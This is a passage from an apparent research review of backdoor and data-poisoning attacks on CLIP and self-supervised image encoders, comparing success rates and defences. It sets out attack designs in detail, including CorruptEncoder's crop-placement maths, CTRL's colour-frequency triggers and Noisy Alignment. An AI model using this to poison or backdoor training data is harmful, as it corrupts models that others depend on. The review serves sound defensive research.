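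Huang and colleagues report that density-ratio detectors find the poisoned pairs easily, while existing methods for detecting backdoor examples fail on CLIP. A scan of Conceptual Captions takes less than 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. That is about one GPU-hour, compared with the roughly 100 that Carlini and Terzis needed to train a single model on the same data. The scan isn't the only cost, though. The unusual neighbourhoods arise because the model has learned the backdoor, so a developer has to train on the suspect data, remove the flagged pairs and train again. (Repairing the first model is the alternative, and some later attacks are designed to survive it.)

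When Huang and colleagues ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison, it flagged many ordinary mismatches between images and captions. Some came from websites that had replaced a missing picture with a placeholder, which the dataset still paired with the old caption. Split-view poisoning exploits the same kind of change, so somebody has to look at the flagged images to tell harmless replacements from attacks.

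### The birthday-cake backdoor

The scan also found a more serious problem in Conceptual Captions, a repeated image with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". Because the image and caption kept appearing together, a model could learn the same kind of rule from them as from an attacker's pairs. Huang and colleagues used these pairs to recover a trigger, a visual pattern they could add to any other image.

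They tested it on a released model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The model classified all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set zero-shot, with the cake caption added to the usual 1,000 class descriptions. With the trigger, it assigned 98.8% of the photographs to the cake caption. This is a higher success rate than Carlini and Terzis achieved by deliberately poisoning 300 pairs.

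The added class makes the test favourable to the backdoor. ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so someone using the ordinary 1,000 classes would never see that label. The trigger might still cause errors, but the wrong class predicted would depend on the other descriptions. The test also used the exact wording from the training data, so it doesn't show whether "a photo of a birthday cake" would match the triggered pictures as strongly.

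A high success rate for a reconstructed trigger doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because patterns optimised against a clean network can sometimes push most pictures into one class too. The stronger evidence is that the trigger came from pairs the detector had already picked out, and led to their caption. It is also harder to say exactly where the behaviour came from because the tested model had trained on Conceptual 12M, while the scan was of the smaller Conceptual Captions. The same or very similar pairs presumably occur in both.

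Huang and colleagues describe the backdoor as unintentional, and none of this is evidence of an attack. An attacker would have no obvious reason to make photographs resemble a birthday-cake icon. A more likely source is a stock-image website that published nearly identical designs with nearly identical descriptions.

Repetition like this is common in web data. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a single link to a blank white image on a computer-driver website appears 27,162 times in LAION-2B-en, and that more than half of the dataset's captions are duplicates. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports about 148 million duplicated links in DataComp-1B, a filtered subset of CommonPool. Deleting repeated links removes only some of the repetition, because the same picture often appears at several addresses.

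Most duplicates probably don't create a backdoor. To create one, the repeated image needs a distinctive feature that the model can recognise in other pictures, and its captions need to have a consistent meaning. A blank image has no such feature, and a placeholder for thousands of different missing pictures has conflicting captions. The cake pairs met both conditions. Anyone who discovers an accidental backdoor can use it against models that have learned it, without poisoning any data.

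## Poisoning unlabelled photographs with a visible patch

The attacks on CLIP described so far used captions to link the trigger to a concept. When a model trains on images alone, an attacker who wants it to associate a patch with Rottweilers has to create that link through the images. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, did this by pasting a patch onto some of the Rottweiler photographs in an unlabelled training set.

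### The attack and how often it worked

Saha and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images. They picked a category at random and pasted a coloured square, 50 pixels wide, at a random position on half of its images. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set. They repeated the experiment with ten different pairs of category and patch.

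After training, they froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe on 1% of the labelled images, none of which had a patch. They then pasted the patch onto all 5,000 validation images and counted the false positives, meaning images of other categories that the probe assigned to the target category. The attack success rate is this count divided by 4,950, the number of validation images that don't show the target.

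Three of the attacked methods, BYOL, MoCo v2 and MSF, train an encoder to give two augmented views of an image similar embeddings. MoCo v2 is contrastive and takes its mismatched examples from a stored queue of recent embeddings. MSF also pulls each view towards the nearest neighbours of its partner. Two older methods use puzzles. Jigsaw trains the network to put shuffled tiles in order, and RotNet trains it to recognise the angle of a rotated picture. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of an image.

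| Method | False positives, clean model | False positives, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| MAE | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |

The counts are averages over the ten pairs, all on patched images. They rise steeply for the first three methods, but the patch still failed on about seven pictures in ten with BYOL and nine in ten with MoCo v2. The success rate also varied widely between pairs. With BYOL, it was 74% when the target was a gas mask and 6% when it was a vacuum cleaner. Each category had its own patch, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the category or the patch caused the difference. The poison did not reduce clean accuracy, which for MoCo v2 was 49.9% without it and 50.1% with it.

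Labelling more data improves the classifier but also makes the backdoor more effective. When the probes were fitted on 10% of the labels, the average rates rose to 38% for BYOL, 30% for MSF and 12% for MoCo v2.

The attack needed a much higher poison rate than the attack on CLIP, which worked about half the time at 0.01%. When Saha and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images for MoCo v2, putting the patch on every image of the target category, the success rate was 34%. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the backdoored model was hardly different from a clean one.

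They also tried the full ImageNet, where poisoning every Rottweiler picture affects only 0.1% of the data. The probe then classified 1,013 patched pictures as Rottweilers, about 2% of the possible total. It classified many others as similar breeds such as the Doberman, so the patch had moved pictures into the dog region of the representation space, but not reliably to one breed. That limits an attacker who needs an exact label, though it might be enough for one who only wants a patched object to be classified as some kind of dog.

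An attacker can target a category that the developer did not have in mind. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) added 700 patched photographs of one dish from a food dataset to ImageNet-100. They then fitted a probe to classify 101 kinds of food. With a BYOL encoder, the patch caused the probe to classify 63% of pictures of other foods as the target dish, averaged over four target dishes.

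### Why the patch takes on the category's meaning

Random cropping could explain how the backdoor forms. Sometimes one view of a poisoned Rottweiler photograph will include the patch and the other won't. Training pulls the embeddings of the two views together, so the patch might acquire the embedding of a Rottweiler.

Saha and colleagues tested this by changing how MoCo v2 made its views. For each poisoned photograph, one view came from the patched version and the other from the clean original, so the patch could never appear in both. The average count fell from 461 false positives to 52, or about 1%. To make sure the model learned to recognise the patch, they then added patched pictures from random categories, with the patch allowed in both views, and the count was 47.

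They concluded that the attack probably doesn't depend on the patch appearing in only one view. They hypothesized that it works when both views contain the patch. A patch looks nearly the same in every crop, which makes it an easy feature for matching two views, so the encoder becomes very good at detecting it. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as a feature of Rottweiler pictures. At test time the patch is strong enough to outweigh the rest of the image.

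Pasting a patch onto 5% of the training images regardless of category, ten times as many as in the main attack, lowered accuracy on patched pictures only from 46.6% to 41.7%. This fits the explanation above, since a patch that appears with every category doesn't become associated with any particular one.

The results for Jigsaw and RotNet also fit this explanation, because neither method pulls two views together. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because probes on those encoders reached only about 20% accuracy on clean images, compared with 50% to 62% for the other three. The encoders may have learned too little about a category such as Rottweilers for the patch to become associated with it.

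The masked autoencoder (MAE) is a more interesting case because it is accurate. However, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on clean labelled images because a linear probe performed badly, and this might have erased a backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning alone on MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo, using the same vision transformer architecture as the MAE. Fine-tuning the whole backdoored network cut its false positives from 1,709 to 686, which is still 14%. Their own backdoored MAE, also fine-tuned, had 98. They averaged the MAE result over only four target categories, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain it. The training method probably matters too.

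### Making the two crops catch different things

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CorruptEncoder, an attack that relies on a mechanism Saha and colleagues had found no evidence for. It cuts a target object, such as a dog, out of its photograph, pastes it onto an unrelated background and puts the patch beside it, rather than patching the photograph itself. If one of two random crops contains only the dog and the other contains only the patch, training pulls their embeddings together. Three photographs of the target category are enough to supply the objects, whereas the earlier attack needed hundreds.

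The attacker can't control the crops but can arrange the picture so that useful ones are more likely. Zhang and colleagues assume square crops with side $s$, equally likely to be any size up to the shorter side $S$ of the background. Let $p_1(s)$ be the chance that one crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the chance that the other contains the whole patch without touching the object. The attacker wants to maximise

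$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds.$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that when the object and patch are side by side, the object should go in a corner, which leaves the widest free space for the patch. The patch should go in the centre of that space, where crops of many sizes can surround it without reaching the object or the edge. They also proved that the background should be exactly as tall as the object, because extra height adds crops that contain neither the object nor the patch. They had no exact solution for the background's width, but found through a numerical search that the best value was about twice the object's width.

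If the object is 200 pixels square, the patch is 40 pixels square and the background is 400 pixels wide and 200 tall, a 100-pixel-square crop can start at any of 300 horizontal and 100 vertical positions, or 30,000 in total. A third of these put the crop inside the object. The crop contains the patch if its top-left corner falls within a particular 60-by-60-pixel region, which covers 3,600 positions, or 12%. The chance that one crop falls inside the object and a second, independent crop contains the patch is therefore 4%. Averaged over all crop sizes, $p$ is about 2.2%.

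If the background were 800 pixels wide, $p$ would drop to about 0.6%, because most crops would land on empty background. If it were 250 pixels wide, the space beside the object would be only 50 pixels across, and hardly any crop could catch the patch alone. Either crop can play either role, so the useful share at the best width is about 4.5%. With 650 pictures and 200 passes through the data, training would see nearly 6,000 useful pairs. (Real augmentation doesn't choose crop sizes uniformly, so this is only a rough guide.)

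In the experiments, success did peak when the background was twice as wide as the object. With MoCo v2 and 650 poisoned images, CorruptEncoder succeeded 96.2% of the time on ImageNet-100, compared with 5.5% for the attack by Saha and colleagues. On a classifier for 100 other ImageNet classes, CorruptEncoder succeeded 89.9% of the time and the earlier attack 14.3%. Without random cropping, CorruptEncoder's success rate fell to 2%, which confirms that it relies on the crops.

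### Suppressing everything except the patch

If somebody puts the patch on a test photograph of a panda, the panda still pulls the image's embedding towards those of other pandas. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks were weak because they taught the encoder to associate the patch with the target but not to ignore the rest of the picture.

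Their argument splits the embedding $v$ of a triggered image into a part along the target's embedding $u$, with length $\alpha$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The similarity to the target is then

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}.$$

Training can raise the similarity by increasing $\alpha$ or by shrinking $v_\perp$, the part that still describes the panda. For example, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.6, shrinking $v_\perp$ from length 0.8 to 0.2 raises the similarity from 0.6 to 0.95.

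Each poisoned image in Noisy Alignment joins a photograph of the target, edge to edge, to an unrelated photograph of the same size with the patch at its centre. If the two crops fall as intended, one shows part of the target and the other shows the patch surrounded by irrelevant content. Matching the crops teaches the encoder to discard that content whenever the patch is present. The attack uses target photographs less efficiently than CorruptEncoder, because Chen, Gui and colleagues used one for every poisoned image.

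At a poison rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment succeeded 84.8% of the time with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL and 64.8% with SimCLR. With SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL, it reached 97.1%. These attacks all depend on where a crop falls, unlike a frequency trigger, which spreads a faint pattern across the whole image.

### Whether the one-view control contradicts the cropping attacks

Saha and colleagues found that a patch in only one view has almost no effect, but CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment are designed to put it in only one view. The results are compatible because the patched view contains different things in these two attacks than in Saha and colleagues' experiments.

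In the control, both views came from the same photograph of a Rottweiler and usually showed the dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog. The patch was just a difference between the views, and contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore such differences, as it does with colour shifts. In a cropping attack, the view with the patch doesn't contain the target. The two views have little in common, so the encoder can match them reliably only by giving the patch an embedding like the target's. This resembles a poisoned CLIP pair, with a picture of the target in place of the caption.

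Chen, Gui and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this reading. In one experiment, they controlled training directly and paired unrelated, patched pictures with photographs of the target. The patch was again in only one view, but the attack's success rate with MoCo v2 was 97.3%.

How the original attack works is less certain. Ordinary crops of a patched Rottweiler photograph will sometimes separate the dog from the patch by chance, and those pairs could account for some of the attack's success. The control still allowed such splits, since the crop from the patched version could miss the dog, yet the attack almost stopped working. That suggests chance splits aren't the main cause. But the control also trained the encoder to ignore the patch, which may have cancelled the effect of those splits.

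### How far to trust the success rates

Several groups have run the same attacks on ImageNet-100 at the same poison rate, with very different results.

| Who ran the attack | Saha's attack, MoCo v2 | Saha's attack, BYOL | CorruptEncoder, MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 9.3% | 29.1% | – |
| Tejankar and colleagues | 14.2% | 42.0% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.5% | – | 96.2% |
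| Chen, Gui and colleagues | 50.9% | 70.2% | 55.1% |

The last row uses an improved version of CorruptEncoder, which makes its lower score more surprising. The choice of target probably explains some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used a single breed of dog for this comparison, while the original study's results for MoCo v2 ranged from 2% to 30% across categories.

Training length also matters. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200. CorruptEncoder's success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 100 passes and then often declined. They reported the rate at the end of training, so a developer who stopped earlier might have got a stronger backdoor. These factors don't fully explain the range from 5.5% to 50.9%, and each group that proposed a new attack reported that it was much more successful than older ones.

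Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), who were not promoting an attack of their own, reached more cautious conclusions in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. They ran six image-only poisoning attacks in one framework and report that low success rates were a general weakness. They found that CorruptEncoder depends heavily on the later task and that the attack by Saha and colleagues is sensitive to image resolution. Noisy Alignment held up better across datasets and training methods. Even when an attack rarely produced the chosen label, the patched images still clustered together, whatever they originally showed.

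### Distilling the encoder on clean images

Saha and colleagues proposed a repair that doesn't require finding the poisoned images. A developer uses the backdoored encoder as a teacher and trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate it on clean, unlabelled images. The researchers used a distillation method called CompRess, which compares each image with a random set of reference images and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities. Because none of the images carries the patch, the student isn't trained to copy the teacher's response to it.

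In MoCo v2 encoders poisoned at the higher rate of 1%, the repair reduced false positives from 1,683 to 38, a rate of under 1%, when it used a clean set a quarter of the size of ImageNet-100. Accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a clean set only 5% of the size of ImageNet-100, the backdoor was still nearly gone, but accuracy dropped to 32.1%.

The method also works against the newer attacks. Zhang and colleagues used it to cut CorruptEncoder's success rate to about 1%, and Chen, Gui and colleagues report less than 1% for Noisy Alignment, again with a loss of accuracy. But it needs tens of thousands of images that the developer knows are clean, which anyone training on unreviewed web pictures probably doesn't have.

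### Searching for the patch

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch to work without trusted data. The developer trains an encoder on the suspect images and groups their embeddings into 1,000 clusters. For each image it tests, the method finds the small region that most influences the image's cluster, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. If many of them move to the same cluster, the region behaves like a trigger. To save time, the search samples a few images per cluster and repeatedly drops the least suspicious clusters, so it tests only about 6% of the dataset. A classifier trained on the 20 most suspicious patches then scans the whole dataset, and the developer removes the images it flags and retrains the encoder.

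PatchSearch found 98% of the poisoned images in the original attack on BYOL. About 40% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed only about 1,100. The model's false positives fell from 2,080 to 33, while its accuracy stayed at about 66%. The search took 1.5 hours for a vision transformer that needed 16 hours to train.

Tejankar and colleagues' search for poisoned images works less well when the backdoor is weak, because the trigger then moves few images between clusters. For MoCo v2, only about half of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. They addressed this by searching with a different encoder that had learned the backdoor more strongly.

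Another defense, an augmentation called *i*-CutMix, pastes pieces of other training images into each picture, which makes the encoder less likely to rely on one small region. On MoCo-v3 it reduced false positives from 1,709 to 242 and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Combining it with PatchSearch cut false positives to 19, about the same as for a clean model.

The later attacks are harder to find. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PatchSearch found 84% of the images poisoned by the original method, but only 37% of CorruptEncoder's images, whose backgrounds vary much more. When they replaced the patch with a large, faint overlay, PatchSearch found 2.7%, and that version of the attack still succeeded 72% of the time. Against Noisy Alignment on MoCo v2, PatchSearch removed 38,710 images, nearly a third of the dataset, but missed more than half of the poisoned ones. The attack succeeded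 61% of the time on the retrained encoder.

Zhang and colleagues disrupted the mechanism directly by taking the second crop from a region only slightly larger than the first, so that the two crops would tend to contain both the object or both the patch, rather than one of each. This cut CorruptEncoder's success rate from 89.9% to 0.9%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 60.8% to about 56%. Allowing the crops to lie further apart restored the accuracy and most of the attack's success.

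Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) report in *DEFUSE* that the density-ratio detector that found poisoned pairs in CLIP's training data doesn't transfer to encoders trained on images alone either, because poisoned images don't stand out in the same way. Their alternative checks each input when someone uses the encoder. An image generator reconstructs a picture from the input's embedding, and a separate encoder compares the reconstruction with the original. A patched photograph of a cat may be reconstructed as a Rottweiler or as nothing recognisable. Such a mismatch exposes the trigger, and the check also works on triggers that aren't visible patches. The method outperformed existing detectors on both image-only and image-text encoders.

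## Frequency triggers and why learned invariance can help the attacker

Cropping attacks succeed only when random crops fall in the right places. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, removed that dependence with an attack called CTRL, which spreads a faint trigger across the whole image so that almost any crop contains it. They also claim that contrastive learning is easy to backdoor because of its most useful property, invariance, which means that the encoder gives different views of the same image similar embeddings.

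### A pattern that survives cropping

CTRL separates a picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and changes only the colour, because people notice small changes in colour less than small changes in brightness. The attacker uses a mathematical transform to write each colour channel as a sum of regular waves, some broad and some fine, then slightly strengthens a few of the fine waves and converts the result back into a picture. The added pattern repeats across the whole picture and is too faint to see.

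The attacker adds this pattern to some photographs of the target class, such as trucks, and leaves the rest of the dataset unchanged. As in the attack by Saha and colleagues, the model learns to link the trigger to the target class only because the trigger appears in photographs of trucks.

Li and colleagues compared their pattern with a patch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. With SimCLR, the patch succeeded 33.2% of the time in a random position but only 10.5% of the time when fixed in the lower right corner, about what guessing would give. They attribute this to crops, which often cut the patch off or distort it, and they consider a corner the worst place for it.

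However, the colour pattern doesn't survive every augmentation. Li and colleagues' training converted each view to greyscale with a probability of 20%, which discards the colour channels and the trigger with them. Both views therefore keep their colour 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and only one does 32% of the time.

### Success rates and the strength of the trigger

The table gives CTRL's success rates when the attacker poisons 1% of the training images. The encoders' clean accuracy was about the same as without the attack.

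| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

These success rates are much higher than those of the randomly placed patch, which reached at most 53.1% on CIFAR-10 and 10.2% on ImageNet-100 in the same tests. But 1% is a high poisoning rate. It amounts to 500 images in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the target class, and to as many images as a whole class contains in the two datasets with 100 classes. Cutting the poisoning rate to 0.1% lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR by 61 percentage points.

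The trigger in these tests was also twice as strong as the one in the poisoned training images. An attacker can choose the two strengths separately, keeping the pattern faint in the training data, which someone might inspect, and making it stronger at test time. The paper's headline success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 needed a test-time pattern five times as strong as the training one. At equal strength, the success rate with SimCLR was 36% in one experiment and 67.3% in another, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their evidence that the pattern is invisible concerns the poisoned training images, so it doesn't show that people would overlook the pattern at five times that strength.

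CTRL's success rate also depended on the encoder network. It was 85.3% with the standard ResNet-18, but 54.8% with SqueezeNet and 38.3% with ShuffleNet, which are both smaller.

### The argument that invariance ties the trigger to the target

Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simple model of the encoder. Let $x$ be a clean photograph of the target class, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the photograph with the trigger added. They assume that the encoder's response to the combination is a blend of its responses to the two parts:

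$$f(x_*)=(1-a)f(x)+a\,f(r),$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Contrastive training compares this embedding with that of a second view, marked with a plus sign. Multiplying the two blends gives three terms:

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+)=(1-a)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+a^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+a(1-a)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right].$$

The first term compares the truck with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the third compares the trigger with the truck. Training increases the total. Embeddings have unit length in this model, so the first two terms can't exceed $(1-a)^2$ and $a^2$. Once they reach those limits, the total can rise only if the trigger's embedding moves closer to the truck's.

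To turn this into a bound, suppose that training has raised the similarity of the two triggered views to at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Subtracting the largest possible values of the first two terms leaves

$$a(1-a)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]\ge 1-\varepsilon-(1-a)^2-a^2=2a(1-a)-\varepsilon.$$

If the two products in the brackets are about equal, dividing by $2a(1-a)$ gives

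$$f(x)\cdot f(r)\ge 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2a(1-a)}.$$

The attacker wants the trigger to work on other images, for example a photograph $\tilde x$ of a cat. With the trigger added, its similarity to the truck is $(1-a)f(\tilde x)\cdot f(x)+a\,f(r)\cdot f(x)$. Li and colleagues assume that the encoder spreads different images evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where two random directions are nearly at right angles. The first part then averages zero, and the expected similarity is at least

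$$a-\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-a)}.$$

If $a=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, then $2a(1-a)$ is 0.42, and the similarity between trigger and target is at least 1 − 0.05/0.42, or 0.88. The triggered cat's expected similarity to trucks is at least 0.3 − 0.05/1.4, or 0.26.

The bound guarantees that the trigger moves the embedding towards the target, but not that it moves far enough to change the label. In this model, the triggered cat still keeps 70% of its original embedding. If two ordinary cats have a similarity of 0.8, the triggered one would have a similarity of about 0.56 to other cats, and a classifier could easily still label it a cat.

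The bound also rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, it peaks at 0.68 when $a$ is about 0.84 and reaches zero when $a$ is about 0.97. Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger can be too strong, and their measurements support this. The formula is weak evidence for it, though, because the real similarity could stay high even as its lower bound falls.

### What the mixing formula already assumes

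The blend itself causes a more serious problem. If $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ both have length 1, the squared length of the blend is

$$(1-a)^2+a^2+2a(1-a)\,f(x)\cdot f(r).$$

This equals 1 only if $f(x)\cdot f(r)=1$, meaning the truck and the trigger have the same embedding. A point partway along the straight line between two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. So if the encoder mixes unit-length embeddings exactly, and the result also has unit length, the trigger and target embeddings must already coincide. This follows from the premise without any training on pairs of views.

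The argument fails even if the blend is exact, though Li and colleagues say it is only approximate in real encoders. Suppose that the trigger and the truck are at right angles, that $a=0.3$, and that both views produce the same blend. The blend has length 0.76, so its product with itself is 0.58. The derivation treats the missing 0.42 as a gap that training can close only by moving the trigger towards the truck. But cosine similarity divides by the lengths, so it is already 1 for two identical blends, and aligning them further cannot reduce a loss based on it.

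Training can still pull the trigger and target together when the two views show different things, as in the cropping attacks. The derivation doesn't model such differences, so it can't show how much they contribute in CTRL. Dai and colleagues gave the same derivation in 2026 as the explanation of why the attack works, but the measurements are better evidence.

### Measuring the entanglement

Li and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the overlap between triggered images and the target class. To measure it on CIFAR-10, they added the trigger to 1,000 clean images from all ten classes. For each triggered image, they found the 100 nearest neighbours among augmented clean images. The entanglement ratio is the average share of those neighbours that belong to the target class.

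As they made the trigger stronger, both in training and at test time, the ratio rose from zero to 100% and then fell gradually back to zero. The attack success rate rose and fell in the same way, but at slightly higher trigger strengths. In a classifier trained on labels, by contrast, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there however strong the trigger became.

The ratio and the success rate naturally rise together, because the ratio is nearly the success rate of a classifier that labels each image by its neighbours. The fall with very strong triggers is more informative. Such a trigger obscures the truck underneath it, so the encoder can match two views of a poisoned image by the trigger alone, and nothing links the trigger to trucks any more. A label would still link them, but this training uses no labels.

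But training on poisoned data does not always produce entanglement. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked the similarity between triggered images and the target class while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10. With CTRL, the similarity stayed low throughout, and the attack succeeded only 32.2% of the time. They attribute this to the part of contrastive training that pushes different images apart. Training treats two poisoned truck images as a mismatched pair, so it works against the similarity that their shared trigger gives them.

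Their own attack, BLTO, trains a small network to add a faint pattern suited to each image, and repeatedly checks the patterns against a simulated contrastive training run. It succeeded 84.6% to 94.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and more than 96% on ImageNet-100. Much of this success may not come from a backdoor. When Chen, Gui and colleagues applied BLTO's patterns to CIFAR-10 images, encoders trained without poisoned data assigned 80% to 90% of them to the target class. Subtracting this baseline left only 9 to 18 percentage points attributable to poisoning.

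### Learning the trigger together with the object

A classifier trained on labels usually learns a backdoor quickly, because a fixed trigger is easier to recognise than an object such as a truck, and several defences depend on this. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same is true of contrastive learning by attacking both supervised and contrastive learning with similar triggers.

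In the supervised attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and in some runs it dropped to almost zero within the first few epochs. In the contrastive attacks, the two losses fell at a similar pace. Li and colleagues also measured entanglement in the embeddings, this time in the opposite direction, by counting how many neighbours of a clean target image were poisoned. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% were, roughly the same as the share from the target class itself. In supervised models, poisoned images were no closer to the target class than images of other classes were.

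They also truncated a poisoned SimCLR encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on the features from each truncated version. Between the shallowest cut and the deepest, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. The encoder seems to build up its response to the trigger through the same stages as its response to ordinary objects.

The loss curves are the weakest part of this evidence. On a poisoned image, a supervised loss measures whether the model has learned the attacker's label, whereas a contrastive loss measures whether the model can match two views of the image. Adding a faint pattern to a truck barely changes that matching task, so the losses should be similar whether or not the model learned to associate the trigger with trucks. Similar losses do, however, defeat any defence that looks for unusually fast learning.

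Anti-Backdoor Learning, one such defence, sets aside the training images whose loss falls fastest. When it set aside 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised attack but only 2.4% in the contrastive one, little better than picking images at random. Another defence, fine-pruning, removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. It eliminated the supervised backdoor after removing about 240 neurons, but against the contrastive one it had to remove almost all the neurons, and accuracy on clean images fell along with the attack's success rate.

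SCAn, a third defence, checks whether the embeddings in one class look like a mixture of two groups. In the original CTRL experiments, Li and colleagues found that it detected 28% of triggered inputs, compared with 97% for a patch in a supervised classifier. Those two cases differ in both trigger and training method. When they put CTRL's pattern into a supervised classifier, SCAn detected 63% to 68%, so the pattern accounts for about half of the gap and contrastive learning for the rest. The later study compared patches under both training methods and found a much smaller gap. With 2% false alarms, SCAn detected 76.7% of the patched inputs in the contrastive model and 85.5% in the supervised one.

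Entangled images can still be easy to find in other ways. In their later study, Li and colleagues found that triggered images sit among the target class but lie much closer to one another than clean images of any class do. (Poisoned pairs in CLIP are detectable for the opposite reason, because the few patched images are isolated.) At a poison rate of 1%, a clustering method that looks for dense groups found 99.6% of the poisoned images with no false alarms, in an hour and a half. A version that took ten seconds found 96.6% but also flagged 10.2% of the clean images. Retraining on the remaining images brought the attack's success rate to 13.3%, close to chance.

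The fast version is sensitive to its settings. With a stricter setting, it missed about 100 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attack on the retrained encoder still succeeded 43.8% of the time. All these tests used CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large web dataset, where ordinary near-duplicates also form dense groups.

### Triggers that the encoder learns to ignore

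Learned invariance does not always help the attacker. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that some faint changes to the whole image, including photo filters and slight warping, work well as triggers on supervised classifiers but poorly on self-supervised encoders. Their attacker was a malicious supplier, who should find it easier to plant a backdoor than a data poisoner would.

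Attacks that used one of two photo filters as the trigger succeeded only 25.9% and 21.5% of the time on average, across six combinations of pretraining data and downstream task. Attacks using CTRL's pattern averaged 29.3%, ranging from 3% to 98%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that triggers like these resemble the augmentations used in training. A filter, for example, changes a picture's colours much as a random colour shift does.

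They prove an extreme version of this. Suppose an encoder is perfectly invariant to its augmentations, so every augmented version of an image has the same embedding. If the trigger is one of those augmentations, a triggered image has the same embedding as the clean image, and no classifier that uses these embeddings can tell them apart. The proof takes one line because the result almost restates the assumption, and it doesn't cover real encoders, which are never perfectly invariant, or triggers that merely resemble an augmentation.

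In one experiment, a classifier using a SimCLR encoder's embeddings had trouble distinguishing warped images from ordinary augmented ones, even though warping isn't one of SimCLR's augmentations. The encoder had apparently become insensitive to a wider range of small changes than it was trained on.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then designed a trigger to differ as much as possible from the augmentations in hue, saturation and brightness, while staying hard to see. The attack succeeded 99.1% of the time on average. When they removed the part of the method that keeps the trigger different from the augmentations, success fell from 99.6% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.0% to 52.3% on traffic signs. These drops are the best evidence for their explanation, because the rest of the attack stayed the same.

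### When invariance helps and when it hinders

The two findings are consistent because augmentation preserves some triggers and changes others. Invariance helps the attacker when both views of a poisoned picture still contain the trigger, because the encoder can then use it, along with the features of the target class, to match the views. It hinders the attacker when augmentation removes the trigger from one of two otherwise similar views, or makes changes that look like the trigger. Training then teaches the encoder to ignore the trigger, as in the control experiment by Saha and colleagues.

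CTRL's pattern can fall into either case, depending on the developer's choice of augmentations. The pattern consists of fine detail, which crops and flips preserve but blur removes. Li and colleagues trained without blur, although it is common in contrastive learning. Chen, Gui and colleagues ran CTRL on CIFAR-10 with and without blur, the most direct test of the condition. The table shows their results beside those of other groups.

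| Who ran CTRL | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, BYOL | ImageNet-100, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, original study | 85.3% | 61.9% | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues, later study | 98.3% | 61.5% | 42.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | 23.9% | 46.6% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues, with blur | 22.0% | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues, without blur | 81.1% | 67.9% | – |
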